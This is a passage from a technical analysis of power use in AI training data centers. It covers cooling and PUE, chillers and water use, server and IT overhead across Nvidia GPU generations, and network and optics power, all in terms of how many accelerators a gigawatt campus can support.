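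The reference campus's 714 MW of IT equipment would need about 178 MW for chillers at the first model's ratio of 4 to 1. That is within the 172–229 MW that the rule of thumb gives for cooling, so a peak PUE of 1.4 is reasonable for a campus that relies on air-cooled chillers in hot weather.

At 7 to 1, the chillers would need only 102 MW, peak PUE would drop to about 1.29, and the same gigawatt could support about 370,000 accelerators instead of 341,000. Without any chillers, peak PUE would be about 1.15, and the gigawatt could support about 415,000. Both counts are optimistic because they leave out the extra fans and pumps for cooling towers or dry coolers.

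Whether a site needs chillers depends largely on how warm its supply water can be. In the inefficient air-cooled design that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe, the water enters the hall's cooling units at 7 °C. Outdoor air is rarely cold enough to cool water to that temperature, so the chillers have to run in most locations.

NVIDIA allows coolant to enter Rubin racks at up to 45 °C and reports that it leaves at about 55 °C. Facility water typically has to be 2–3 °C cooler than the coolant to transfer heat through the heat exchanger, so it could be at about 42 °C. A dry cooler can produce water that warm even when the air is above 30 °C. When chillers have to run, warmer water also reduces the compressor's work. NVIDIA cites industry estimates that each extra degree cuts cooling energy costs by about 4%.

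The 45 °C limit is not a safe assumption for the reference campus because it has Blackwell racks, for which NVIDIA claims only that liquid cooling reduces dependence on chillers. Rubin racks have no fans, but earlier liquid-cooled servers used cold plates only for the GPUs and CPUs and cooled everything else with air, so their halls need air cooling as well as the liquid loop.

### Hot weather and water limits

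NVIDIA's director of data center cooling, Ali Heydari, expects that designs with dry coolers might need chillers for about 1% of the year in some climates. That is about 88 hours, which would hardly affect annual PUE, but the effect on peak PUE could be much larger. If a campus has to run chillers on its hottest afternoons, it must reserve power for them year-round and cannot use that power for more chips.

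An operator could leave out the chillers and slow the chips down during hot weather instead. If all 88 hours fell within the 100-day training run and the chips ran 20% slower during them, the run would lose less than 1% of its compute. The operator would probably gain much more than that by using the chillers' power for more chips.

Evaporating water is another way to avoid chillers or make them more efficient. It works best in dry air, so a hot desert site can benefit more than a humid one, but deserts tend to be short of water. Microsoft uses evaporation to cool the air for its data centers near Phoenix, Arizona. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that these sites use more than 2 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, compared with a company average of 0.3. At 2 liters per kilowatt-hour, the reference run's 1,800 GWh would require 3.6 billion liters.

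TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* reports that Amazon used 0.12 liters of water per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and Google used 1.15. Google's PUE is 1.09, lower than the roughly 1.15 that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues gave for Amazon. This fits the observation in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* that using water on site can often lower PUE. But two companies are too few to measure the tradeoff, since their buildings and climates also differ.

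A campus that cannot get enough water may have to accept a higher peak PUE and fewer chips. More campuses may face this problem if construction speeds up in subtropical and desert regions, as Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) expect in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*. They also caution that cooling with little or no use of chillers is not yet practical in every climate.

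### Published values

The most common industry benchmark comes from the Uptime Institute's annual survey of data center owners and operators. Donnellan and colleagues report an average annual PUE of 1.52 for 2026. This average gives a small, old server room the same weight as a large, new site. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weights sites by capacity instead and gets 1.36.

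Dietrich and Donnellan (2025), in *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size*, found that 67% of sites above 20 MW had a PUE below 1.5, compared with 37% of those below 1 MW. Age as well as size contributes to this difference, because newer sites had lower PUEs than older ones and the largest sites in Uptime's data tend to be newer.

Epoch AI's peak PUE of 1.4 is the rounded average of Uptime's 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more and the 1.35 that SemiAnalysis used for a typical colocation site, where a landlord provides the building and power for other companies' servers. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) used the 1.35 to estimate the energy needed to process each unit of training text. Neither figure measures the ratio of facility capacity to IT capacity, so the 1.4 is an informed assumption.

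The table shows how many of the reference accelerators a 1 GW campus could hold if each published value were its peak PUE.

| Sites covered | PUE | Type of figure | Accelerators per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's fleet, 2025 | 1.09 | Measured annual average | 438,000 |
| Specialized AI sites in the US, 2023 | 1.14 | Annual average | 419,000 |
| Hyperscalers | 1.2 | Epoch AI's default for peak PUE | 398,000 |
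| Typical colocation site | 1.35 | Assumed for energy estimates | 354,000 |
| Uptime's survey, weighted by capacity, 2026 | 1.36 | Reported annual average | 351,000 |
| Other operators | 1.4 | Epoch AI's default for peak PUE | 341,000 |
| Uptime's sites of 30 MW or more | 1.44 | Reported annual average | 332,000 |
| Uptime's survey, all sites equal, 2026 | 1.52 | Reported annual average | 314,000 |

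The 1.14 comes from a US government report that Epoch AI uses for its data on GPU clusters. The same report gives a national average of 1.43, so specialized AI sites already had much lower overhead than ordinary data centers in 2023.

Google's measurements give a better idea of how much hot weather matters. Google reports an average PUE across its fleet of 1.09 for 2025 and 1.11 for the third quarter, which includes the northern summer. The highest value that quarter was 1.22 in Storey County, Nevada, where the twelve-month average was 1.15. Every other campus stayed at or below 1.16, including two in Singapore's hot and humid climate. These are quarterly averages, so PUE on the hottest afternoons must be higher. Still, Epoch AI's default of 1.2 for hyperscalers looks reasonable for most of these sites.

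High power usage effectiveness (PUE) values can also have causes other than heat. In the first quarter of 2026, Google reported 1.26 for London and 1.22 for Mesa, Arizona. Both campuses had less than twelve months of data, so partial loading is a more likely explanation than winter weather. Google's list does not show which campuses use liquid cooling, and the campuses also run workloads other than AI training.

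The switchboards at Meta's GB200 site provide a more direct check on the capacity ratio. Their 3 MW limit is 1.2 times Meta's usual IT budget and 1.11 times the raised budget for this cluster. The peak PUE would be somewhat higher than these ratios, which exclude upstream losses.

Lowering peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.1 would let the reference campus hold 27% more accelerators, for a total of about 434,000, and raise the training run from 4.4e27 to 5.6e27 FLOP. Even a perfect facility with a PUE of 1 would hold only 40% more, for a total of about 478,000. A hyperscaler that already has a peak PUE of 1.2 could gain 20% at most.

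### Server fans and total-power usage effectiveness

PUE can rise when an operator switches from air to liquid cooling, even if the switch saves power. Server fans normally count as IT power, but the pumps that replace them may sit in coolant distribution units (CDUs) outside the racks and count as facility overhead. In that case, the switch reduces IT power, which is the denominator of PUE, and the pumps add to the overhead.

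Suppose an air-cooled hall has 100 kW of IT power, including 9 kW for fans, and uses another 30 kW for cooling and electrical losses. Its operator adds liquid cooling, which cuts fan power to 2 kW but requires 2 kW for new pumps. To isolate the effect of the boundary, assume the rest of the overhead does not change.

| | Air cooling | Liquid cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Computing components | 91 kW | 91 kW |
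| Server fans | 9 kW | 2 kW |
| Facility overhead | 30 kW | 32 kW |
| Total power | 130 kW | 125 kW |
| PUE | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| TUE | 1.43 | 1.37 |

The hall does the same computing with 4% less power, but its PUE gets worse. The last row shows total-power usage effectiveness (TUE), which divides total power by the power that reaches the computing components. TUE improves because it counts fan power as overhead wherever the fans are.

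Mission Critical's *Beyond PUE* traces TUE to Michael Patterson of Intel and a working group on energy-efficient supercomputers. They also proposed IT-power usage effectiveness (ITUE), which applies the idea of PUE to the equipment in a rack. ITUE is the energy supplied to the IT equipment divided by the energy that reaches its electronic components. It counts fans, power supplies and voltage regulators as overhead, although the simple example above leaves out the power supplies and regulators. TUE is ITUE multiplied by PUE.

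Vertiv compared several mixes of air and liquid cooling for one data center. Its *Understanding the limitations of PUE in evaluating liquid cooling efficiency* reports that PUE did not change when the share of liquid cooling rose from 61.4% to 68.6%. According to DatacenterDynamics' *What happens when you introduce liquid cooling into an air-cooled data center*, fan power fell by 80% and IT power by 7% between the first and last cases. TUE improved by 15.5%, which would be enough for the same power supply to run about 18% more computing components. Vertiv sells liquid cooling, so it has an interest in this result. The gain would not apply to the reference campus, whose racks are already liquid-cooled.

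The formula's three overhead ratios avoid the fan problem if they all describe the same design. Moving a watt from fans to facility pumps then lowers server overhead and raises peak PUE, and the two changes cancel in the all-in power per accelerator. The reference case does not quite meet this condition, because it takes its server overhead from a liquid-cooled rack, while one of the two sources for its peak PUE is a survey in which 76% of operators have no racks of 30 kW or more. Those operators' sites count more fan power as IT power, which lowers their PUE, but they also tend to need colder water and more chiller power, which raises it. The chiller effect is probably larger, so a peak PUE of 1.4 is likely too high for a new liquid-cooled campus in a mild climate.

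## Power per accelerator, from chip rating to rack

The IT equipment receives 714 MW of the reference campus's 1 GW, but the GPUs' ratings add up to only 410 MW. The other 304 MW supplies the machines that feed data to the GPUs, connect them and store their results. The formula accounts for this equipment with two ratios, server overhead and IT overhead.

### From one chip to a cluster

In each server, CPUs run the operating system and prepare the data, and network cards connect the server to the rest of the cluster. In Nvidia's systems, NVLink switches give the GPUs inside a server a much faster direct link to each other. Server overhead includes the power used by these parts and the fans, as well as the losses in the power supplies.

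IT overhead outside the servers includes network switches, optical links, and storage for training data and saved copies of the model.

The size of a "server" has changed between generations. An H100 server is a box with eight GPUs, and several boxes share a rack. In a GB200 NVL72, the NVLink switches join 72 GPUs, so the whole rack counts as one server.

### H100: from 700 W to about 1,500 W

The H100 has a TDP of 700 W. Nvidia's DGX H100 server holds eight of them and draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per GPU. The other 575 W goes to the rest of the server. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) lists CPUs, network cards and power supplies, and smaller items include the fans and 2 TB of memory. The server overhead factor is therefore 1,275 ÷ 700, or 1.82.

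NVIDIA (2023) published the expected peak power of every part of a SuperPOD, its standard cluster design, which has 127 of these servers (1,016 GPUs).

| Part of the cluster | Peak power | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 711 kW | 700 W |
| Rest of the servers | 584 kW | 575 W |
| Network switches | 118 kW | 116 W |
| Storage | 22 kW | 21 W |
| Management machines | 7 kW | 7 W |
| Total | 1,442 kW | 1,419 W |

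The equipment outside the servers adds 11%, for an IT overhead of 1.11. Patel and Nishball estimate a higher IT power per GPU for a much larger cluster, about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1,500 W each. Their breakdown adds up to slightly less, because they put the other IT equipment at about 10%, which would bring 1,275 W to 1,400 W and the cluster to 140 MW. The 150 MW may be rounded, or it may include some of the extra layers of switches that large clusters need. Either way, the IT power of an H100 is between 1,400 and 1,500 W.

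EPRI also uses about 1,500 W, and notes that this matches the 150 MW that xAI's Memphis data center draws for 100,000 H100s. But EPRI's power figures for data centers include cooling, while Patel and Nishball's 150 MW is IT power alone, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. If the Memphis site had a peak PUE of 1.2, only 125 MW would reach the IT equipment, or 1,250 W per GPU, which is slightly less than the rating of the server alone. xAI's 150 MW may refer to IT power, or its servers may draw less than their rating, as servers in other measurements do.

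### GB200: from 1,200 W to about 2,090 W

A GB200 NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware* also lists nine trays of NVLink switches, two Ethernet switches for management, and shelves of power supplies.

*GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) estimates the rack's power from its parts. Each circuit board holds two GPUs and one CPU and receives 2,700 W. The GPUs' TDPs total 2,400 W, leaving 300 W for the CPU and the rest of the board. A tray has two of these boards and a maximum power of 6.3 kW, so another 900 W goes to its eight fans and other parts. The 18 trays total 113.4 kW, and the whole rack totals 123.6 kW, including power supply losses.

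| Layer | Per GPU |
|---|---|
| GPU | 1,200 W |
| CPU and rest of the board | 150 W |
| Fans and rest of the tray | 225 W |
| NVLink and management switches, power supply losses | 142 W |
| Total | 1,717 W |

Published ratings for the rack range from about 120 kW, in NVIDIA's documentation, to 132 kW, from HPE, a server maker that sells the rack. These ratings equal 1,667 and 1,833 W per GPU. The reference case's server overhead of 1.53 corresponds to the 132 kW rating.

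The higher rating may describe what the power supplies can deliver rather than what the parts draw. NVIDIA lists eight power shelves of 33 kW each, with enough redundancy that four can run the rack, and four shelves supply 132 kW. Patel and colleagues estimate that a different product, the NVL36x2, also draws about 132 kW. It spreads 72 GPUs over two racks, and it draws that much because it has twice as many NVLink switch chips and needs extra cables between the racks.

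The choice of rack rating matters little to the campus calculation, because the 1.2 MW that NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives for a block of eight racks already includes the other IT equipment. The total is therefore 2,083 W per GPU whatever the rack itself draws. With a 132 kW rack, IT overhead is 1.14, which raises 1,833 W per GPU to about 2,090 W. With a 120 kW rack, IT overhead would have to be 1.25 to reach the same total.

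An analyst who takes the two ratios from different sources can get the wrong GPU count. For example, multiplying the 120 kW rating by 1.14 gives 1,900 W per GPU, which would put 376,000 GPUs on the reference campus instead of 341,000.

The 1.2 MW figure is a round number for a block of only 576 GPUs. NVIDIA says the design can grow beyond 128 racks, or 9,216 GPUs, but the reference campus would have more than 4,700 racks. A network of that size needs more switching per GPU, so the campus's IT overhead could be higher than 1.14.

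The two systems compare as follows, using 1,500 W for the H100 and 132 kW for the GB200 rack.

| | H100 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip TDP | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| Rest of the server or rack | 575 W | 633 W |
| Storage, management and cluster network | 225 W | 257 W |
| IT power per GPU | 1,500 W | 2,090 W |
| Server overhead | 1.82 | 1.53 |
| IT overhead | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Server overhead × IT overhead | 2.14 | 1.74 |

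At a peak PUE of 1.4, a gigawatt could run about 476,000 H100s or 341,000 GB200 GPUs. Each GB200 GPU's supporting equipment uses slightly more power than an H100's, but the chip itself uses 71% more, so the ratio of total power to chip power is lower for the GB200.

### How Epoch AI arrived at 1,700 W per H100

Epoch AI based its 2024 figure of 1,700 W on the H100 SuperPOD. It divided the cluster's expected average power, about 1.4 MW, by 1,016 GPUs and by 700 W to get an overhead factor of 1.96. Multiplying 700 W by 1.96 and by a PUE of 1.2 gives 1,646 W, which Epoch AI rounded to 1,700.

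This 1.96 covers all IT equipment, while the 1.53 that Epoch AI later calculated for the GB200 covers only the rack. Multiplying 1.53 by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives a comparable GB200 figure of 1.74, which is 11% below 1.96. Comparing 1.53 directly with 1.96 would overstate the drop as 22%.

The 2024 calculation also used the SuperPOD's average power instead of its peak. This makes little difference because NVIDIA lists 10.2 kW per server for both, reasoning that AI work keeps the servers at or near their peak. Using peak power raises the factor from 1.96 to 2.03, the same factor Epoch AI used for other computing hardware in its Grok 4 estimate.

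The PUE has a larger effect. With a factor of 2.03 and the reference case's peak PUE of 1.4, an H100 would need about 1,990 W, and the 16,000 GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 405B would need 32 MW instead of Epoch AI's 27 MW. Epoch AI's lower PUE is defensible here because Meta, which trained the model, is a hyperscaler. For an H100 site run by a smaller operator, 1,700 W per GPU is probably too low.

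### Overhead in newer systems

In August 2025, EPRI wrote that it was unclear whether server overhead would fall with future chip generations. Ratings for newer systems suggest it has fallen, though most of the drop may have come in one step.

Blackwell Ultra is an upgrade of the Blackwell generation used in the GB200. HPE gives 132–140 kW for the 72-GPU Blackwell Ultra rack, the GB300 NVL72, at most 6% more than its figure for the GB200 rack. If the new GPU's TDP is above about 1,270 W, server overhead fell. The table below assumes 1,400 W.

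NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, is now in full production. NVIDIA rates the 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack at 227 kW at the "MaxP" setting. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA raised the GPU's rating from 1,800 W to 2,300 W (*Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*).

| System | Chip TDP | System rating | Per GPU | Server overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, server of 8 | 700 W | 10.2 kW | 1,275 W | 1.82 |
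| GB200 NVL72 | 1,200 W | 120–132 kW | 1,667–1,833 W | 1.39–1.53 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 1,400 W (assumed) | 132–140 kW | 1,833–1,944 W | 1.31–1.39 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2,300 W (reported) | 227 kW | 3,153 W | 1.37 |

Overhead clearly fell from the H100 to the GB200 at either rack rating. Whether it fell again with Vera Rubin depends on which GB200 rating is correct. If the GB200 rack draws 132 kW, the ratio fell from 1.53 to 1.37, another large drop. If it draws 120 kW, the ratio barely changed, from 1.39 to 1.37.

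From the H100 to Vera Rubin, the chip's power rating rose by a factor of 3.3, while the power of the rest of the server rose by a factor of about 1.5, from 575 W to 853 W per GPU. Liquid cooling limited the increase by reducing the need for fans, and Vera Rubin racks have none. More CPUs per GPU added power, since the newer racks have one CPU for every two GPUs and the H100 server has one for every four. But Nvidia's CPUs can share a power budget with the GPUs beside them. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected a version of the rack with x86 CPUs, the standard type in servers, to need much more peak power because its CPUs and GPUs could not share a budget.

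The improvement doesn't depend on putting 72 GPUs in one rack. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* lists a liquid-cooled server with eight Rubin GPUs at about 24 kW, or 3,000 W per GPU, slightly less than in the large rack. M Computers' *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025) lists an air-cooled server with eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs at about 14.5 kW, or 1,813 W per GPU. This is also slightly less than in the rack, although the GPUs in the two products may not have the same TDP.

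Specifications that change before launch can produce false trends. Dividing the current rack power of 227 kW by the total for 72 chips at their earlier rating of 1,800 W each gives an overhead of 1.75, which wrongly suggests that Vera Rubin has a higher overhead than the GB200. The rack also has a lower power setting, Max-Q, which Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown* puts at about 190 kW. Dividing that by the total for 72 chips at the full 2,300 W each gives 1.15, which is far too low for a rack that also powers 36 CPUs and its switches.

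Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 MW for a whole site with 1,152 GPUs. The GPUs fill 16 racks that draw 3.63 MW, so everything else adds up to 38% of rack power, while IT overhead and peak PUE add 60% in the reference case. The 5 MW is probably facility power, because the blueprint includes cooling towers. If so, each GPU needs 4,340 W, and a gigawatt would support about 230,000 GPUs, compared with 199,000 under the reference ratios. Supermicro sells the equipment and may be describing favorable conditions, but Vera Rubin's tolerance for warm coolant makes overhead below the reference case plausible.

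### Google's and Amazon's chips

Nvidia's ratios may not apply to other companies' accelerators. EPRI lists 400,000 Trainium2 chips and 450 MW for the first phase of Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana where Amazon provides computing for Anthropic. That is 1,125 W per chip including cooling, compared with 2,930 W for a GB200 GPU. Dividing 450 MW by the GB200 figure would give only 154,000 chips.

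Using Trainium2's own TDP with Nvidia's overheads could still give the wrong power per chip. The reference case's three ratios multiply to 2.44, which would give 1,125 W only for a chip with a TDP of about 460 W. Dividing a real site's total power by its chip count avoids this error because the total already includes every layer of overhead. A Trainium2 is slower than a GB200 GPU, so more chips do not necessarily mean more computing.

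The ratios 1.53 and 1.14 have no exact equivalents for Google's TPUs, because a ratio of rack power to chip power would count a different share of the network. Patel and Nishball describe water-cooled racks of 64 TPUs, joined by optical switches into groups of up to 8,960 chips, so one network connects TPUs both within and between racks. In Nvidia's design, NVLink connects the GPUs inside a rack and a separate network connects the racks. An estimate for a TPU campus therefore needs the measured or rated power of a complete TPU installation.

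*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists Amazon's Trainium3, AMD's Helios and Google's TPU as rack-scale competitors to Nvidia's design. A 2030 campus may well use one of them.

### Common counting errors

Dividing facility power by chip TDP causes the largest error. On the reference campus, 1 GW divided by 1,200 W gives 833,000 GPUs, 2.44 times the correct number. The training FLOP would be too high by the same factor.

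Confusing a GB200 superchip with a single GPU causes a twofold error. If the site's IT power is public, dividing it by the number of units usually shows which one was counted. About 2.1 kW per unit suggests GPUs, and about 4.2 kW suggests superchips. This test requires knowing the chip generation, because a single Vera Rubin GPU needs about 3.6 kW at the same IT overhead.

Counting dies causes similar confusion. Each Blackwell GPU has two dies, or single pieces of silicon, in one package. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* explains that a fast link joins the two into a single GPU. Some accounts of Vera Rubin call the standard rack "NVL144" after its number of dies. Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks*, for example, lists 144 dies in 72 packages, while NVIDIA now calls it NVL72 and counts 72 GPUs. Either count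 works if the power and speed figures use the same unit, die or package. Multiplying 144 dies by the speed of a full package overstates the rack's computing capacity by a factor of two.

Adding up power supply ratings also overstates how much power a server draws. NVIDIA lists six 3.3 kW supplies in its H100 server, for a total of 19.8 kW, but the server draws at most 10.2 kW. It can lose two supplies and still run at full performance. Likewise, the eight power shelves in a GB200 rack total 264 kW, twice what the rack can use.

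### How much lower overhead could add

EPRI estimates that removing server-level overhead could improve efficiency by at most a factor of two, equivalent to two or three years of normal progress in chips. The gain from removing all of it is smaller for newer systems, falling from 82% for the H100 to 53% for the GB200 and 37% for Vera Rubin.

On the reference campus, a 53% gain would raise the number of GPUs from 341,000 to 522,000 and the compute of a 100-day run from 4.4e27 to 6.8e27 FLOP. Removing the storage, management machines and cluster network as well would allow 595,000 GPUs and 7.7e27 FLOP. No operator could reach either figure, because the GPUs would have no CPUs to feed them data and no switches to connect them.

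Matching Vera Rubin's server overhead of 1.37 is a more realistic goal. With the same GPUs and the other ratios unchanged, the campus could then hold about 381,000 GPUs and do 4.9e27 FLOP in 100 days, a gain of 12%.

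## Power used by network switches and optical links

IT overhead adds 14% to server power, or 257 W per GPU in the reference case. Epoch AI applies the same percentage to all chip types. The share of this overhead used by the network between the racks depends on how many GPUs it connects, how fast their ports are, and how many of the links are optical.

### Why training needs a network

A frontier model is too large for one chip's memory. Patel and Nishball estimate that the parameters of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model and the data needed to adjust them take up as much as 10.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy would fill at least 135 GPUs.

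Developers usually combine three ways of dividing training among GPUs. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the arithmetic of each layer and combine their partial results several times per layer. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a few layers of the model and passes its output, called activations, to the GPU with the next layers. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs has a full copy of the model and trains on different data. After each step, the groups add up their gradients, the corrections each has calculated, so that all copies stay the same.

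Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links, so developers keep it on the short-range network inside a server or rack. On Blackwell GPUs, this network (NVLink) carries 7,200 gigabits per second (Gb/s) per GPU in each direction. The network that joins racks and buildings handles most of the pipeline and data-parallel traffic. In a GB300 cluster, it carries 800 Gb/s per GPU (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026, *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*). Server overhead already includes NVLink's power, so this section counts only the network outside the rack.

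### Counting links and switches

Large clusters often connect their GPUs through a fat tree, a network with several tiers of switches. Each GPU connects to a switch in the first tier, first-tier switches connect to the second tier, and so on. The network is non-blocking if all GPUs can send at full speed at once, whichever GPUs they send to. This requires each switch to have as much capacity going up as it has coming in from below.

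In a three-tier network, each GPU needs the equivalent of three links: one to the first tier, one from the first tier to the second, and one from the second to the third. An optical link has a transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light, so three links need six transceivers. Fierce Network reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also put the number at about six per GPU.

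The same links occupy five switch ports, because the sixth end is at the GPU's server. If each switch has *k* ports, each GPU needs 5/*k* switches, and the power per GPU is:

network power = 6 × transceiver power + 5 × switch power ÷ *k*

*Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (Thürmer, Scotto di Perto et al., 2026) lists maximum power ratings of 9 W for a 400 Gb/s transceiver and 17 W for an 800 Gb/s one. It gives 913 W, excluding optics, for a switch built on Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 chip. That is 7.1 W per port if the switch provides 128 ports at 400 Gb/s, or 14.3 W per port if it provides 64 ports at 800 Gb/s.

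At 400 Gb/s, the speed used in H100 clusters, transceivers use 54 W per GPU and switches use 36 W, or 90 W in total. At 800 Gb/s, they use 102 W and 71 W, or 173 W in total. These totals are 5% and 9% of the reference rack's power per GPU. The 14% overhead covers either network and leaves 84 to 167 W per GPU for storage, management machines and smaller networks. One of the six transceivers per GPU plugs into the server's network card, so if the server's power rating includes it, this calculation counts it twice.

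The 800 Gb/s result agrees with a more detailed model by Patel and colleagues, although neither is a measurement of a running cluster. They estimate that 200,000 GB300 GPUs on a three-tier network would need 435 MW of IT power, with 9% of it, or 196 W per GPU, going to networking. The network between GPUs accounts for 86% of that networking power, or about 168 W per GPU.

### Changing the number of tiers and links

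With *L* tiers of *k*-port switches, each GPU needs 2*L* transceivers and 2*L* − 1 switch ports, and the network can connect at most 2(*k*/2)^*L* GPUs. Three tiers can connect 65,536 GPUs with 64-port switches and 524,288 with 128-port switches. The reference campus has 341,000 GPUs, so it needs the larger switches or a fourth tier. The 173 W figure above is based on the assumption that a 128-port switch at 800 Gb/s uses as much power per port as the Tomahawk 5.

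Operators can save power by giving the network's upper tiers less bandwidth, which is called bandwidth oversubscription. Patel and Nishball describe a Meta design that divides up to 32,000 GPUs into eight islands. GPUs within an island communicate at full speed, but the tier that joins the islands has one-seventh of the bandwidth. Developers can run data parallelism over these slower links because it sends the least data.

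Copper cables can replace the shortest optical links. They need no transceivers but reach only 2 or 3 meters. Nvidia recommends connecting the eight GPUs in an H100 server to eight different first-tier switches, so that each can reach more distant GPUs through a single switch. Those switches are often too far away for copper. Putting one switch in the middle of the rack brings all eight GPUs within reach of copper cables, but more of their traffic must then pass through the upper tiers.

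The table applies the wattages above to each arrangement.

| Network | Transceivers per GPU | Switch ports per GPU | Power at 400 Gb/s | Power at 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tiers | 4 | 3 | 57 W | 111 W |
| Three tiers | 6 | 5 | 90 W | 173 W |
| Four tiers | 8 | 7 | 122 W | 236 W |
| Three tiers, 7:1 oversubscription at the top | 4.3 | 3.3 | 62 W | 120 W |
| Three tiers, copper to the first switch | 4 | 5 | 72 W | 139 W |
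| Three tiers, both changes | 2.3 | 3.3 | 44 W | 86 W |

If the reference case's 2,093 W of IT power per GPU includes 173 W for the network, adding a fourth network tier would reduce the number of GPUs on the campus from 341,000 to about 331,000. Using copper and oversubscription together would raise it to about 356,000, so the whole range is less than 8%.

The choice of equipment can affect power use as much as the number of tiers. Nvidia's Quantum-2 switch has only 64 ports at 400 Gb/s and uses 747 W with copper cables. A non-blocking network of 100,000 GPUs would need four tiers of these switches and use about 154 W per GPU, compared with 90 W for three tiers of Tomahawk 5 switches. Patel and Nishball report that the network cards in Nvidia's first 400 Gb/s Spectrum-X systems each used 50 W more than the standard ones, which adds 5 MW to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

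### Where a transceiver spends its power

A conventional transceiver is a module that plugs into the front of a switch or server, typically 15–30 cm from the chip it serves. The electrical signal from the chip weakens and distorts over that distance. In the transceiver, a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans up the signal, and a driver circuit uses it to vary the light from a laser. At the other end of the fiber, a detector turns the light back into an electrical signal, which another DSP cleans up.

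The Next Platform's *Nvidia Weaves Silicon Photonics Into InfiniBand And Ethernet* (2025) gives Nvidia's power breakdown for a 1.6 terabit-per-second (Tb/s) transceiver as 20 W for the DSP and 10 W for the laser, with no separate figure for the driver.

Nvidia also presented figures for 400,000 GPUs with 2.4 million transceivers that use 40 MW, including 24 MW for the lasers. That would make the lasers' share 60% instead of a third, but the two totals are probably for different port speeds. Per transceiver, 24 MW is 10 W, which matches the laser in a 1.6 Tb/s module, while 40 MW is 16.7 W, which matches a complete 800 Gb/s module. Optics and Photonics News' *NVIDIA Looks to Co-Packaged Optics for AI “Factories”* (2025) gives 24 MW for all the transceivers, which is too low at either speed.

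Nvidia uses copper inside the rack because optical links would use much more power. Carrying NVLink's 7,200 Gb/s over conventional optics would take nine 800 Gb/s links per GPU, with 18 transceivers that together use 306 W. That is 22 kW for a 72-GPU rack, or about a sixth of the rack's total power.

### Linear and co-packaged optics

Linear pluggable optics remove the DSP from the transceiver and leave signal cleanup to circuits in the switch chip. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) projects that such modules will be 25–50% more efficient than conventional ones. Lumentum, which sells optical components, says in *Why Power, Not Compute, Limits AI Scaling* that keeping the DSP for sending but removing it for receiving can cut module power by 30–40%. Patel and colleagues estimate that using linear optics throughout the network between GPUs would cut the cluster's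 transceiver power by 36% and its total network power by 16%.

Co-packaged optics (CPO) convert electrical signals to light in the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal travels a much shorter distance, so the optics need no DSP. Nvidia says that signal loss falls from 22 to 4 decibels, so about 40% of the signal's power remains instead of less than 1%.

According to Nvidia's figures, co-packaged optics (CPO) cut the power of a 1.6 Tb/s port from 30 W to 9 W, a factor of 3.3, though Nvidia advertises a factor of 3.5. Meta, which buys network equipment, reported 15 W for a conventional 800 Gb/s transceiver and 5.4 W for the optics in a Broadcom CPO switch, a factor of 2.8. *Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) claims that Photonic Fabric, a rival product, cuts communication power by 60–90%, but this figure comes from a simulation.

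The saving from co-packaged optics (CPO) also depends on the power assumed for the conventional module it replaces. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* puts a typical conventional module at 21 picojoules per bit, or 17 W at 800 Gb/s. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) puts it at about 10 picojoules per bit, or 8 W, which would make CPO's advantage much smaller. Moving the optics into the switch package can also shift work to the circuits that send data out of the switch chip. If the power of those circuits is included, some CPO designs are hardly more efficient than linear optics.

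Co-packaged optics (CPO) would save only a modest share of the campus's power because the network uses so little of it. Patel and colleagues estimate that CPO would cut the power of a three-tier network by 23% and the power of the whole cluster by 2%. CPO switches with many ports could also let some clusters use two tiers instead of three, which would save 48% of network power and 4% of cluster power. On the reference campus, the 2% saving would make room for about 7,000 more GPUs, and the 4% saving for about 14,000. A single non-blocking network across the campus could not achieve the larger saving, because two tiers of 512-port switches connect only 131,072 GPUs.

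Operators also have reasons to delay adopting CPO. They can replace a failed transceiver in minutes and buy a new one from any of many vendors, whereas CPO ties the optics to the switch and its maker. Andy Bechtolsheim, co-founder of the switch maker Arista, still preferred linear optics in 2025, according to APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025).

Nvidia planned to release its first co-packaged optics (CPO) switch for InfiniBand in the second half of 2025 and its Ethernet versions in the second half of 2026. In January 2026, Patel and colleagues wrote that products ready for deployment had arrived only in 2025, and they expected few customers for the first switches. By August 2026, Nvidia was promoting CPO for very large clusters in *What Networking Scales Very Large GPU Clusters Without a Transceiver Power Ceiling?* Launch plans and marketing do not show how many CPO switches operators had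 installed by late 2026, so conventional transceivers are the safer assumption for a late-2026 campus.

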